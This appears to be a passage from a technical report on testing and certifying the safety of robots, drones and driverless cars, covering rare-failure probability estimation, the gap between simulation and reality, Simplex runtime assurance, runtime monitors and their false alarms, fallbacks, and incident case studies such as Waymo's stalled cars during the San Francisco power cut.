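| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 | −1,491 |

Random simulation ran for 26 hours and found no failures. A simple academic driver model crashed in 40% of random runs, so a search method that works on such a model may not work on a commercial planner.

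The search chose the noise, so 94.6% is not the truck's failure rate. The difference between the two average log-probabilities corresponds to a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰ in probability density, though some of it may come from differences in how long the runs lasted. If the noise model is right, this suggests that most of the collisions found by adaptive stress testing would almost never happen in practice. The collisions were also very similar to one another, a problem known as mode collapse. The diffusion method found far fewer collisions, but they were more varied and about as likely as ordinary random runs.

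Engineers still have to work out what caused each collision. Of the nine that the diffusion method found, Warner and colleagues attribute five to the planner. In the other four, the truck would have needed to brake harder than 7 m/s², which it couldn't do. The researchers also grouped the noise sequences from adaptive stress testing into three typical patterns. Each pattern caused collisions again in every scene they tried, so the patterns could serve as regression tests after a fix.

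### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Neither search shows how often the robot would fail in service. To see how that rate can be estimated, suppose a drone crashes whenever a sideways gust exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, and that gusts follow a standard normal distribution. The true failure probability P is then about one in a million.

If a robot fails with probability P in each simulated run, estimating P from n random runs gives a relative error of √((1 − P)/(nP)). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100/P runs, which is 100 million when P is one in a million. At three minutes per run, one computer would need about 570 years.

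Importance sampling draws the gusts from a different distribution q, which makes failures common, then gives each failure a weight of p(x)/q(x) to correct for this. If the engineer centres q at 4.75 and keeps the same spread, about half of the runs fail. The weight of a failure at gust x is

w(x) = e^(−4.75x + 4.75²/2)

A gust of exactly 4.75 counts as 1/79,000 of a failure, because q produces such gusts 79,000 times as often as the real wind does. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. It is correct on average because multiplying q by the weight p/q gives back p, the real wind's distribution. The variance of one run is about 5.4 times P², so a relative error of 10% requires about 5.4/0.1² = 540 runs, which take 27 hours.

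Importance sampling works this well only if the engineer knows where the failures are. Subset simulation, which Corso and colleagues call multilevel splitting, approaches them in stages:

1. Simulate 1,000 random runs and keep the 100 that came closest to failure.
2. Copy these 100 until there are 1,000 again, and make small random changes to each copy without letting it become safer than the worst of the 100.
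3. Keep the closest 100 of the new set, and repeat until they include failures.
4. Multiply the fractions kept at each stage.

In the drone example, the stages reach gusts of about 1.3, 2.3, 3.1, 3.7, 4.3 and finally 4.75 standard deviations. Each of the six stages keeps one run in ten, so the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Estimating this probability with a 10% error would take about 32,000 runs if all the samples were independent, but the copies resemble one another, so the real number is higher.

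| Method | Runs for a 10% error | What the engineer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 100 million | How often each disturbance occurs |
| Subset simulation | At least 32,000 | The same, and how close each run came to failure |
| Importance sampling | 540 | The same as for random simulation, and where the failures are |

Subset simulation works well when danger grows gradually, but it can miss a software crash that gives no warning, because the runs just before the crash look as safe as any others.

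### A confident answer that is 32 times too low

Suppose the drone also crashes when a gust from the other side exceeds 4 standard deviations, perhaps because a camera mount catches the wind. This raises the true failure probability to about 33 in a million. An engineer who doesn't know about the second kind of crash still centres the samples at 4.75. These samples fall below −4 only about once in 10¹⁸ runs, so the engineer reports a failure probability of one in a million, with an error of 10%.

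Even with a million runs, the answer is still 32 times too low, though the reported error shrinks to 0.2%. The method is unbiased in theory only because a single run that landed at −4 would count as 14 trillion failures. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this type of underestimate can look well supported, because the usual estimate of its error is also small.

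A defensive mixture is a partial remedy. It draws a fraction α of the runs from the suspected failure region and the rest from ordinary conditions. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), so an engineer can calculate a valid upper bound on the failure probability even if the suspected region is incomplete.

But with this protection, the test again needs many runs. If half of the runs are ordinary, the drone test needs about 190,000 runs for a 95% chance of producing at least one crash from the other side. Ruling out every unknown region with a probability above one in a million takes about 6 million runs, half of them ordinary. The 540 runs are enough only if there is already good reason to think that no important region is missing.

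*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a defensive mixture on a simulated drone that had to stay within a band of heights. The true failure probability was about 1.37%. After a million runs, the method gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for random simulation. The bound stayed valid even though some failures fell outside the region where they were expected. However, this failure rate is more than 10,000 times higher than one in a million, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for very rare failures.

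Another test checked a safe set for a car following another. The set was based on braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car braked at 3 m/s². About 0.85% of the starting conditions in the "safe" set led to a collision, nearly all of them close to its edge. A team could use the same method to check the safety filters described earlier.

Arief and colleagues propose learning a region that contains more than the true failures, so that any error makes the estimate too high. Their guarantee assumes that if a disturbance causes a failure, any more extreme one does too, which is plausible for gusts but not for pedestrians. In the doorway example, a person walking at 1.4 m/s collides with a cart that keeps its speed, but someone hurrying at 2 m/s has already passed.

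### How simulated failures can differ from real ones

All these probabilities describe the simulator. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) says drone failures after the move from simulation to hardware come from details such as turbulence, motor delays, sensor noise, lighting and reflected satellite signals. It argues that researchers need to learn which of these differences affect safety and which affect only performance. That is a better goal than making everything more realistic, because some details, such as perfect shadows, don't help predict whether a cart stops in time.

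The level at which a simulator models sensing also limits what a search can find. Warner and colleagues added noise to a vehicle's reported position, which can reveal how the planner handles a wrong position but not what happens when the camera misses the vehicle. To test that, engineers have to simulate the raw images or laser echoes, or add missed detections at rates measured on real sensors. Those rates have to include cases where several sensors miss the vehicle at the same time because rain has wet their windows.

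For robots with arms, contact causes the most trouble. Suppose two fingers each press on a 2 kg box with 30 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, they can support 30 newtons, which is more than the box's weight of 19.6 newtons. If the cardboard is damp and the coefficient is 0.3, they can support only 18 newtons, and the box falls. No search algorithm will find this failure in a simulator that gives all cardboard a coefficient of 0.5.

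A simulator can also create false failures. If a finger moves at 0.2 m/s and the simulator updates every 10 milliseconds, the finger can sink 2 mm into the box before the simulator registers contact. With a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, this produces a sudden force of 40 newtons that a real box might never experience. Search algorithms tend to find such errors because they look for extremes. Rerunning each failure with a shorter time step eliminates many of the false ones. The main applications in Corso and colleagues' survey are cars and aircraft, perhaps partly because contact is hard to model.

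Some differences between simulation and reality come from the software around the robot. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026) argues that researchers underestimate the information and performance lost where separate pieces of software and hardware connect. For example, a simulator that pauses until the planner has finished can hide an overloaded computer. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the simulator runs in real time and exchanges data with the robot's actual computer, so the test includes any delays in its commands.

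### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

Even a perfect simulator gives the wrong failure probability if engineers misjudge how often disturbances occur. In the original drone example, with only one kind of crash, small errors in the assumed spread of the gusts have a large effect:

| Real gusts | Failures per million runs |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 1.0 |
| 10% more variable | 7.9 |
| 20% more variable | 38 |

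An engineer needs about 190 independent wind measurements to know the spread to within 10%. That many measurements still provide almost no evidence about whether gusts near 4.75 standard deviations are as rare as a normal distribution implies. Once simulation has reduced the statistical error to 10%, further simulation is therefore largely wasted, and the team should measure the wind instead.

Treating related errors as independent can be worse. Suppose the truck's position estimate is off by at least two standard deviations in the same direction for 50 time steps in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is about 10⁻⁸², but one bent sensor bracket can cause it on an ordinary day. Some of the seemingly impossible collisions in the truck study might therefore be more likely than their calculated probabilities suggest. Grouping each robot's recorded errors by day and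 by sensor can show whether they persist.

Warner and colleagues partly avoid the problem by setting the simulated noise to the worst that the truck's sensor specification allows. A sensor that meets the specification should then do at least as well as the simulated one. This replaces a guess about frequency with a requirement that engineers can test, but it still assumes that smaller errors are never more dangerous than larger ones.

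DNV, which employs one of Dietrich's co-authors, lists the realism of the simulator and the assumed operating conditions among the assumptions behind any certified failure rate in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. A team that uses such a rate in a safety case should state both assumptions next to it.

### Pairing simulated and real trials

A team can check its simulator by running the same scene in simulation and on the real robot. In the fuzzing study above, four of six faults found in simulation also appeared in field flights. With only six faults, the true share that carries over could be anywhere from 22% to 96%. The two that did not appear involved safety functions: the drone's failsafe behaviour and its geofence, which keeps it inside a permitted area. Because the simulator was unreliable for these functions, engineers should test them on real aircraft first.

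This comparison covers only failures that the simulator produced. Real failures that the simulator missed are more dangerous, and a team must also repeat scenes that looked safe in simulation to look for them in reality. By the 3/n rule, the team needs 300 such trials without a failure to show that fewer than 1% of simulated successes would fail in reality.

Comparing distances gives much more information per trial than comparing only whether the cart succeeded. Suppose a team stops the cart 30 times in front of a foam block and finds that the real gap is on average 8 cm smaller than the simulated one, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the differences are normally distributed, the team can be 95% confident that at least 95% of real gaps are no more than 19 cm smaller than the simulated ones. The team can then treat every simulated gap below 19 cm as a possible collision. This correction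 applies only to the floors, loads and speeds in the 30 trials.

Real trials are more useful when each is designed around a specific uncertainty. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025), which covers small drones, links every step of a test flight to a known uncertainty so that engineers can interpret the result. When a flight's results differ from the simulation, they may need to go back and test individual components in the real world.

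### Chambers, tracks and staged obstacles

*A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) recommends moving from pure simulation to hardware-in-the-loop tests and then to field trials. It notes that many commercial drone developers rely mainly on field trials because they lack time or equipment. Relying mainly on field trials is risky, but without physical tests a team can't check whether its simulator is accurate.

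Different kinds of physical test supply different evidence:

| Test | What it can measure | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weather chamber | Detection range and false obstacles in repeatable fog, rain or cold | Wind, high speeds, large scenes |
| Test track | Braking, slipping and stability at full speed on prepared surfaces | Unplanned behaviour by people |
| Staged obstacles at a real site | Reactions to glass doors, cables or mannequins in ordinary clutter | Combinations nobody staged |
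| Long trial in normal work | Wear, overheating, network faults, odd habits of users | Events rarer than the trial is long |

Engineers should measure the conditions in a chamber rather than rely on its settings, as the earlier example of artificial rain showed. They should also test changes between conditions, because tests at steady temperatures can miss some failures. A robot that works well at −5 °C and at 20 °C can still fail when it drives from a cold loading dock into a warm hall and water condenses on its lenses.

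Simulation can help the team choose which physical trials to run. If it predicts that the cart hits an obstacle when deceleration falls below 1.43 m/s², the team can limit the brakes to 1.7, 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3 m/s² and drive the cart at a foam block. A collision at 1.5 m/s² would show that the simulator is too optimistic. The team would learn more from ten trials at each setting than from 40 stops with good brakes.

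The disinfection robot's engineers used two kinds of field test over ten months. Two or three times a week, a developer informally tried to make the robot fail in new ways, for example by giving it awkward waypoints. Once a feature was stable, the team ran it full time for a week with obstacles along the routes, and included cases from the informal tests. The engineers also made the tests harder step by step, so they had fewer possible causes to examine when a test failed. For person detection, they began with a stationary robot, then added moving people and a moving robot, and finally tested the whole disinfection job.

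Ortega and colleagues report that the informal sessions revealed defects that the risk analysis could have missed. The small team made 1,656 recordings but wrote only 46 test reports, because it found its reporting software too slow to use regularly. This makes it hard to calculate a failure rate from the campaign. Automatically logging the start, end and result of every run would have made the campaign much more useful as evidence.

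### Failures nobody thought to model

A search can only combine disturbances that engineers have put into the simulator. For example, a search in a simulator without cranes could not have found the collision that destroyed two of Amazon's drones in Tolleson. Field data doesn't fully solve this problem. *Computing on the Fly* notes that teams collect drone data wherever they happen to fly, which leaves gaps, and that facilities for long tests under changing conditions don't yet exist at the necessary scale.

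Researchers could measure how much such searches miss by testing whether they rediscover failures that caused past incidents. One group would collect incidents from several companies and restore each robot's software and simulator to the version used before the incident. Separate testers, who knew nothing about the incidents, would then search for failures with a fixed budget. If they rediscovered 14 of 20, the method would find an estimated 70% of such failures, with a 95% interval of 46% to 88%.

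The six failures the search missed would be the most valuable result. If the simulator had no cranes, it needs new objects. If it had cranes but the search never raised one into the flight path, the search needs to explore more widely. If a robot left a shop and the software didn't record a failure, the definition of failure needs to change.

The same experiment could test whether AI models help testers think of what engineers overlook. Shrinah and colleagues describe an existing tool, SaFliTe, in which a language model rates how interesting a proposed drone test is. Researchers could also ask a model to propose new objects and events for the simulator, then count how many more incidents the testers rediscover. The incidents would have to be more recent than the model's training data. Otherwise, the model might propose the crane only because the accident report was in that data.

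## Noticing trouble during operation and stopping safely

Searching for failures before deployment won't find all of them, so a robot also has to detect trouble while it is working and respond safely. A runtime monitor checks for signs of trouble and triggers a fallback, such as stopping, when it detects them. The fallback can still fail if the monitor triggers it too late or if stopping is dangerous where the robot is.

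### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture gives a robot two controllers. The robot normally runs on a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify, such as a neural network. A decision module checks this controller's commands and, if they become dangerous, switches the robot to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Simplex therefore replaces the whole controller, whereas the safety filters described earlier usually adjust a command.

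*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the simple controller can keep the robot within its safety limits from then on. The decision module has to switch to that controller while the robot is still in a recoverable state. Because the module checks only at intervals, engineers also allow for the farthest the robot could move between checks.

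Suppose the warehouse cart's simple controller brakes at a = 2 m/s² after a reaction time t of 0.3 s. The capable controller can accelerate at up to b = 1 m/s², and the decision module checks every T seconds. In the worst case, the cart passes one check and then accelerates until the next. The module should therefore let it continue at speed v only if the distance to the obstacle is at least

vT + ½bT² + (v + bT)·t + (v + bT)²/(2a)

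The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the others are the stopping distance from the higher speed. At 2 m/s, this gives:

| Time between checks | Switch no later than |
|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 1.67 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.94 m |
| 0.5 s | 3.44 m |

With two checks a second, the cart would have to brake for anything within 3.4 m, which would make it hard to use in a busy aisle.

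For robots with more complicated motion, the decision module can simulate the fallback from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this is often easier than computing every recoverable state in advance, but that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

The decision module also needs a rule for when to hand control back to the capable controller. If it does this as soon as the danger passes, the capable controller may immediately recreate the danger, and the robot will jerk as control switches back and forth. Rapid switching can even make a robot unstable when each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires the simple controller to stay in charge for a minimum time, so that the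 robot settles first.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex guarantees safety only if the decision module and the simple controller both run correctly. If they share a computer with the capable controller and that computer crashes, nothing applies the brakes. The simple controller also depends on the robot braking as well as its designers assumed, so it can fail on a wet floor even if it takes over on time.

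### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

US Air Force F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot as the capable controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

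Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at almost 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

An automatic pull-up system has to act late enough not to interfere with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. For an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s, a 5 g pull-up takes about 300 m of height once the wings are level. The aircraft descends about 210 m in 1.5 seconds, so the automatic pull-up should begin between 300 and 510 m above the ground.

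The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the 3/n rule, this puts the failure rate in those test conditions below about one in 560. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that two pilots had regained consciousness during the pull-up but would have acted too late on their own.

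This is good evidence that Simplex can work in service, though the problem suits it unusually well. The ground doesn't move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and the air above is usually empty. AFRL notes that the system depends on GPS and that map. It also can't prevent a collision with another aircraft. A robot in a crowd has no complete map and no single manoeuvre that is nearly always safe.

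### What monitors compare

Auto GCAS can calculate when a crash is close. Many robot failures have no such formula, so engineers use other signs of trouble.

| Monitor | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical consistency | Commands with measured motion | Faults that haven't yet affected the motion |
| Sensor disagreement | Two measurements of the same thing | Faults that affect both sensors |
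| Unfamiliar input | Current data with training data | Dangers that look ordinary |
| Predicted task failure | The task so far with successful runs | Sudden failures |

Physical checks take little computation, and engineers can often set their thresholds from known limits. If the cart commands 2 m/s² of braking but measures only 1 m/s², the floor is probably wet or the brakes worn. If it takes 100 readings a second, each with a random error of 0.5 m/s², averaging ten readings reduces the error to 0.16 m/s², which is small enough to detect the shortfall in 0.1 s. But the cart is already braking as hard as it can, so the alarm helps only by making it drive more slowly afterwards.

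When two sensors disagree, the robot still has to work out which one is wrong. If a cart's sensors give different distances to an obstacle, it can use the shorter one to be cautious. A robot with three sensors can follow the majority, as Amazon's older MK27 drone did, unless a single cause makes two of them fail.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can give the earliest warning because it can trigger before anything goes wrong, but unfamiliar but harmless inputs can also trigger it.

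Monitors that predict task failure are mostly for learned controllers. In the usual design, described in *Progress Probes P²* (2026), software scores how far the robot's observations and actions differ from those in successful runs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores, one more accurate and the other faster. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks whether the robot's successive actions are consistent and has a vision-language model watch video of the task. In one set of tests, the two checks together detected every failure but also raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs.

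### Why most alarms are false

When trouble is rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor has a low false-alarm rate. Suppose trouble occurs in one minute of every 10,000, and a monitor catches 99% of these minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. A million minutes would include 100 minutes of trouble and 999,900 normal minutes. The monitor would raise 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

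Catching the last 1% of trouble would hardly change this ratio. Reducing false alarms changes it a great deal:

| False alarms per normal minute | Share of alarms that are real | Working time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 102 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 1 in 11 | 17 hours |
| 0.01% | 1 in 2 | 167 hours |

If the cart has a false alarm every 100 minutes of work and stops for five minutes each time, its availability drops to about 95%. In a fleet of 50 carts, a false alarm sounds about every two minutes, and answering them keeps two or three people busy all day. Those people handle about a hundred false alarms for each real problem, so they are likely to start clearing alarms without looking properly. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

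A milder first response than stopping makes false alarms easier to tolerate. If the cart halves its speed for ten seconds and stops only if the alarm continues, each false alarm delays it by about five seconds instead of five minutes. At 1 m/s it can also stop within 0.55 m on a dry floor. Engineers can require two monitors to agree. If their errors are independent, this reduces false alarms from 1% to 0.01% and still catches 98% of trouble, but dust that triggers one monitor may well trigger the other.

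### When an alarm is worth acting on

Acting on a false alarm can spoil a task that was going well. *MOON* (2026) measured this with simulated robots that follow written directions. In one set of 1,839 runs, 36% failed, so most alarms (375 of 527) were real. The robot's recovery method rescued about 164 of the failing runs and spoiled about 68 of the good ones. If only one run in 1,000 had failed, with everything else unchanged, the same monitor would have spoiled about 240 good runs for each one it rescued. A monitor that helps a prototype can therefore do more harm than good in a finished product that rarely fails.

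Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms are acceptable for a robot arm. They saved a simulated arm's state at many points during each task, then restarted it from those points with different responses. With OpenVLA-OFT on the altered LIBERO-Plus tasks, 13.7% of runs failed, or one failure for every 6.3 successes. They gave a typical successful run a tenth of the weight of a scene reset.

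At that price, a failed run wastes 0.23 resets of time before it reaches the time limit. A false alarm costs one reset plus another attempt, or 1.1 to 1.3 resets in total. Even a monitor that caught every failure at the first step could therefore interrupt at most

0.23/(6.3 × 1.1) ≈ 3.3%

of successful runs before it wasted more than it saved, or 2.8% with the higher cost.

Real monitors did much worse. One that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress caught 88% of failures, but at step 133 of 220 on average. With alarms that late, the monitor was worth using only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 1.0%. The actual rate was 7.3%, although the researchers had tuned the monitor for 5%. A simple timer that stopped every run at step 168 did better than this monitor and about as well as never intervening. On the two main test sets, no monitor clearly beat never intervening,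 although most scored well on the usual detection measures.

Part of the problem was how the robot responded to trouble. Only 14 of 66 failed runs had a point from which carrying on had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. Adding a fixed recovery movement, in which the arm paused, released the object if necessary and drew back, raised this to 34. The same movement reduced the number of recoverable runs for weaker versions of the controller, so engineers have to test each response with the controller it will interrupt.

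All the failures in these tests were simulated timeouts, which cause no injuries. If each failure did as much damage as 100 resets, a monitor that caught every failure would be worth using under the same formula, even if it interrupted most good runs. It makes sense to interrupt a run on slight evidence of possible harm, but to require much stronger evidence when the task is merely going badly.

### Choosing a fallback for each robot

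The monitor can start only a fallback that the damaged robot is still able to carry out.

| Robot | Usual fallback | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | Brake to a halt | Brakes |
| Car | Find a safe place and stop there | Sensors, steering, brakes |
| Drone | Hover, return or land | Enough rotors, a position or height estimate |
| Humanoid | Crouch or sit, then switch off | Leg motors, balance sensors |
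| Arm | Stop and hold the load | Joint brakes, grip |

Stopping safely is easiest for a cart, especially if springs close its brakes when the power fails. A car that brakes in its lane may cause a crash or block an ambulance, so it may have to drive somewhere safer first. If the nearest safe place is 200 m ahead and the car drives there at 10 m/s, it must keep sensing and steering for 20 seconds after the fault, which requires backup computers and power as well as brakes.

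A drone that loses a rotor loses lift and balance. On a four-rotor drone, the controller can slow the opposite rotor to almost nothing, let the body spin, and steer by tilting it. The other two rotors then each have to produce about twice their normal thrust. A drone whose rotors can lift exactly twice its weight would have no spare thrust for steering. With six rotors, shutting down the opposite one leaves four, each needing only 1.5 times its normal thrust. Landing is also safe only if the ground below is clear. From 60 m, a descent at 2 m/s takes 30 seconds, long enough for someone to walk underneath.

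To stop safely, a standing humanoid has to keep its motors and balance control running while it crouches or sits down, because it would collapse if it switched off. If its knees gave way, hips at a height of 0.9 m would reach the floor in about 0.4 s in free fall, at 4 m/s. Lowering the centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.3 m removes two thirds of the energy of a later fall. Engineers can also make the unpowered joints resist motion, so that the robot sinks more slowly.

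A robot arm needs joint brakes that engage and a gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails. A 2 kg box dropped from 1.5 m hits the floor or someone's foot at 5.4 m/s. A spring can keep the fingers closed during a power cut, but they should not stay closed on someone's hand. The robot may need one fallback to avoid dropping a load and another to free a trapped person, along with a contact sensor that can distinguish the two situations.

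### Limiting the damage of a failure

Some failures give no warning, but a robot can move in ways that make a sudden failure less damaging. For example, a robot carrying a bottle of hot water down a hallway should hold it on the side away from a person (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, *Failing Gracefully*, 2026).

Their planner would choose positions x₁, x₂, … that minimise

Σ [V + w·Σ P·S]

V is the penalty for each movement, P is the probability that a failure at that moment would harm a particular object or person, and S is the severity of that harm. The inner sum covers every combination of a robot part and something it could hit, and w sets how much extra movement the designer will accept to reduce harm. The formula leaves out the probability that the robot fails at all, because the method assumes failures are inevitable.

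Nguyen and colleagues also built FailBench, a simulator that can cut power, lock joints, distort sensor readings or weaken a grip, but their experiment tested only dropped objects. A simulated arm carried an object along four paths over a table of items, each assigned a severity of 2 or 10. They ran each path 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop each time, so there were about 15 drops per path.

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Observed harm |
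|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The predictions correctly identified the safest and most harmful paths. However, they rated path 1 slightly safer than path 3, although the observed harm on path 1 was eight times that on path 3. The formula gave the lowest total cost to path 2, the most harmful path. Path 3's movement cost was only 6% higher than path 2's, and its observed harm was 93% lower. With so few drops, chance may explain part of the difference. The prediction also checks only whether the load is above something and ignores how it might bounce or roll.

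The idea is promising, but these results don't yet support relying on its predictions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest training a better predictor on simulated failures. A useful next test would be to drop real boxes and cups several hundred times along each path and check whether the new predictions rank the paths correctly.

### A drone that took off again after an emergency landing

Amazon tested an emergency landing of its MK30 delivery drone in Pendleton, Oregon, on 21 February 2025. Testers put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered there. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the MK30 detected the other drone, descended, struck the cart and came to rest on the ground beside it. The MK30 then made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and crashed. Nobody was hurt.

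The NTSB found that the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle led to the loss of control. The operator reported no earlier mechanical fault. The fallback had to avoid hazards above and below at once, and descending away from the one above brought the drone into the one below. A drone that can't find a clear landing spot might do better to move sideways, if it has room and enough battery.

The second take-off is harder to excuse than the collision, though the report doesn't explain why it happened. A fallback should end in a state that the robot can't leave by itself. After an emergency landing with an impact, the software could keep the motors off until a person has inspected the drone. It would first have to reliably confirm that the drone had landed, because shutting off the motors after a false landing signal in the air would be disastrous. Amazon found this weakness at a test site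 with a staged obstacle, which is a good reason to test fallbacks against pairs of hazards.

### Stalled Waymo cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which delayed responses.

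City records and company figures in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) show 1,593 stalls of more than two minutes among the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. At least 63 stalls ended only when someone came to move the car, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency line, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

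Waymo's remote workers give advice but don't drive. Reuters reports that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, though Waymo said they had never done this outside training. These restrictions limit the harm from a poor connection. During a half-second delay, a car travels 0.4 m at 2 mph but 5.6 m at 25 mph. Companies appear to set their own limits on acceptable delay, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

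Remote advice works only when enough workers are free to give it. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Suppose 50 of them serve the affected area and each request takes a minute. If each of the 829 cars asks for help every half hour, about 28 requests arrive per minute and the workers keep up easily. If unlit traffic lights make every car ask after ten minutes of driving, the workers can still answer only 50 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer about every 17 minutes and stands still for almost 7 of them. With 75 workers, the queue would almost disappear.

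Requesting help is a sensible fallback when one car can't handle a situation, but the power cut left hundreds needing help at once, a common-cause failure of the fleet. The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

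Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but reports of cars causing problems were most frequent between 6 and 8 pm. The suspension stopped new rides, but cars already on the road still had to park or return through the same streets. A fleet operator should therefore set its threshold for suspending service early enough to allow for the time cars need to get off the road, just as a cart has to start braking before it reaches an obstacle.

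After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings, so Waymo would need to show that the cars' own decisions are good enough. The change also addresses only outages. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026 after cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

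SFMTA asked California's regulators to require operators to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them in exercises with the city. An exercise could simulate 800 cars simultaneously losing traffic signals, phone coverage or a major road, with the real number of remote workers answering requests. The most useful results would be the longest 1% of waits and the number of cars that blocked an emergency route, because the average wait could look acceptable even if one car was blocking an ambulance.

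## Correcting failures and deciding whether a robot is ready

A robot that stops safely after a failure will fail the same way again unless engineers find and remove the cause. They then have to decide whether the changed robot can return to work, and some earlier test results may no longer apply to it.

### From one incident to a class of events

Suppose a warehouse robot, a cart with one arm, carries a large box in front of it and drives into the forks of a parked pallet truck. The forks are 8 cm high, so the laser scanner's beam passes over them. The depth camera would normally detect them, but the box blocked its view. The engineers might respond in seven steps:

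1. **Record the incident.** The robot saves its last minute of sensor data, its commands and its software version before anyone restarts it.
2. **Reconstruct it.** Engineers replay the data through the same software, then rebuild the scene in simulation and change one thing at a time. Without the box, the simulated robot stops for the forks.
3. **Find the class of events.** Here it is any low object on the part of the floor that a load hides.
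4. **Limit operation.** Until there is a fix, robots carrying large boxes drive at 0.3 m/s.
5. **Change the system.** The team adds a camera below the load.
6. **Test for new faults.** The new camera might mistake shiny floors for obstacles, for example.
7. **Release the change in stages.** A few robots get it first.

Engineers can check whether they have found the right class of failure by using it to predict other failures. If low objects behind a load are the problem, the old robot should also hit a coiled hose or the foot of a kneeling mannequin. If it stops for both, the cause may be specific to the forks.

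Fixing only the original case would prevent few collisions. Suppose the class contains 50 equally common kinds of object, and the robots hit one of them every 1,000 hours. A fleet that works 200,000 hours a year has 200 such collisions. Training the detector to recognise pallet forks prevents four of them, while a camera that detects 90% of low objects prevents 180. A separate tester can check that a fix covers the class by holding back 20 kinds of object that the engineers never see. If the robot avoids all 20, the team can be 95% confident that it avoids at least 86% of the class, provided the 20 are a fair sample.

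Regulators also look for classes of failure. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA said that driverless-car companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

Limiting a robot's operation gives engineers time for the slower steps. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted its fleet on the day one of its cars drove into a flooded road, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. To react as quickly, a warehouse operator needs to have controls in place before the first incident, such as a speed limit for each aisle or type of load.

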